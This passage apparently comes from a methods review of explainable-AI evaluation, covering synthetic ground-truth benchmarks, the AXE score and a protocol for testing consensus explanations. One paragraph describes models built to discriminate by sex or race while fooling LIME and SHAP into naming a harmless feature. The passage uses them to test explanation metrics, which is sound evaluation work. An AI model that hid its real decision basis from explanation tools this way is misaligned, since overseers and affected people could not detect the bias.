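A planted truth can differ from what the trained network actually uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) raises this objection to benchmarks that define the truth independently of the model. For example, if a table contains a copy of an important feature, a network can use the copy instead and still label every row correctly, so a correct explanation of this network would fail the test.

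*OpenXAI* (2022) addresses the problem by generating data with independent features and clearly separated neighbourhoods, each with stated feature importances. It proves that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the planted explanation. This is a strong answer for those datasets, but they are easier than real data, where correlated features are a major reason explainers disagree. Building the network by hand also removes doubt about whether it follows the planted explanation, but Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism to do so.

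A consensus that succeeds on a small task may not succeed on a large one. Rengasamy and colleagues found that error grew with the number of features, and a photograph has thousands of times as many features as a typical toy table. Failure on a small task is more informative, because if a consensus can't recover a planted answer from a few features, we need a specific reason to trust it on a photograph.

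*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) stresses that the choice of similarity measure can also decide the outcome. On the hand-built network, RISE marked almost every pixel, so it found 100% of the contributing pixels, compared with 82% for Integrated Gradients. But only 1% of the pixels that RISE marked had contributed, compared with 93% for Integrated Gradients.

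### AXE and nearest neighbours

Rawal and colleagues try to do without a true explanation. They argue that a score for explanations should meet three principles:

- Local contextualisation: the preferred explanation should be able to change from one input to another.
- Model relativism: it should be able to change when the model changes.
- On-manifold evaluation: the score should depend only on how the model behaves on realistic inputs, not on artificially altered ones.

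One fixed truth for every row, as in Tan's tables, breaks the first principle. Ablation tests usually break the third.

Their own score, AXE, works on tabular data and models with yes-or-no outputs. For each row, it takes the *n* features that the explanation scores highest, ignoring signs. It then finds the *k* other rows most similar on those features alone, and predicts the model's output for the row from its outputs for those neighbours. The AXE score is the share of rows for which this prediction is right.

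Suppose the data form four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model predicts yes whenever the first feature is positive. For a row near (2, 2), an explanation based on the first feature selects neighbours from the two clusters on the right, where the model always predicts yes. An explanation based on the second feature selects neighbours from the upper two clusters, where the model predicts yes only about half the time. AXE scores the first explanation, which is correct, at about 1.0 and the second at about 0.5.

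For the diabetic patient whose explanations conflicted, AXE gave SHAP 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. Each score depended on only five neighbours, so SHAP beat Integrated Gradients by one neighbour. The two methods had disagreed about whether the patient's body mass index counted for or against diabetes, and AXE can't show which was right because it ignores the signs of attributions.

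The main test of AXE uses models with a known, built-in explanation. Rawal and colleagues recreated ten models that discriminate by sex or race on real rows but behave differently on the artificial rows that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explainer identifies a harmless feature instead. They then wrote competing explanations by hand, each naming one feature, and checked whether the one naming the protected feature got the best AXE score.

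For all ten models, AXE scored the correct explanation (0.955 to 1.000) above the misleading ones (0.680 to 0.765). A score based on changing the top-ranked feature and measuring the effect failed on three models, and one based on changing the other features failed on seven. Both of these scores use artificial rows, as LIME and SHAP do, so the same trick can affect them. A consensus of LIME and SHAP weighted by such a score could therefore contain errors from both the explanations and the weights.

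AXE clearly succeeds against this kind of deception, but the test doesn't show that it measures what a model uses. The models relied on one feature, which was also the best predictor of their outputs. But a feature can predict a model's outputs even if the model doesn't use it. For example, in a table with two identical temperature columns, a model may read only the first, yet AXE scores both equally because they lead to the same neighbours.

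*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, the follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), has the same problem. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may work differently inside. The paper argues that explanations should reveal these differences, and repeats the test on the ten deceptive models. But AXE uses only the data and the model's predictions, so if two models agree on every row, it must give any explanation the same score for both, however differently they work. Rawal and colleagues accept a narrower goal when they describe a good explanation as one that identifies the most predictive features.

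AXE could still be a useful extra check on a consensus for tabular data, especially when both the pool and the weights depend on altered inputs. It would not work well on photographs, because two photographs with similar values at a few pixels may have nothing else in common.

### A protocol for testing the consensus

A fair test would compare the weighted consensus with three simpler alternatives: the equal-weight mean, the best single explainer and a random map.

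1. Define the correct map before running any explainers. For a table with 12 features, for example, the target could be exact Shapley values with a fixed baseline, which require only 4,096 combinations per row. If the target depends on how features are distributed, *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) provides data with known distributions, so that researchers can calculate it exactly.
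2. Build many networks, some by hand and some by training. Include interacting features, correlated features and evidence that consists of something being absent. For trained networks, change the supposedly irrelevant features directly and check that the output stays the same.
3. Fix the pool, the scaling, the ablation test and its replacement value. Calculate the weights without using the planted truth.
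4. Choose the best single explainer on one group of networks and compare all the maps on another. Otherwise the single explainer benefits from hindsight.
5. Measure the distance from the truth in at least two ways, and compare results network by network. A thousand images explained on one network are not a thousand independent tests.
6. Add a copy of one explainer to the pool and repeat the calculation. If the consensus gets much worse, it is too sensitive to near-duplicates.

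Suppose the true map in the four-pixel example is (0.45, 0.15, 0.05, 0.35). The table gives each map's squared error, summed over the pixels. The random map is the equal-weight mean with its pixels shuffled, averaged over every possible order.

| Map | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.17 |
| Explainer B | 0.49 |
| Explainer C | **0.01** |
| Equal-weight mean | 0.07 |
| Consensus, weights from black pixels | 0.04 |
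| Consensus, weights from white pixels | 0.18 |
| Random map | 0.16 |

When the replacement value is black, the weighted consensus does better than the equal-weight mean, so the ablation scores contain useful information about accuracy. But explainer C alone does better than the consensus, and if that held on new networks too, there would be no reason to combine it with the others. When the replacement value is white, the consensus does worse than a random map, although it uses the same three explainers and formula.

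If the weighted consensus beats all three alternatives on new networks, researchers should next add features and correlations until its advantage disappears. That would give a rough idea of how far to trust it on a real network. If the weighted consensus only matches the equal-weight mean, researchers can drop the ablation test and no longer need to choose a replacement value.
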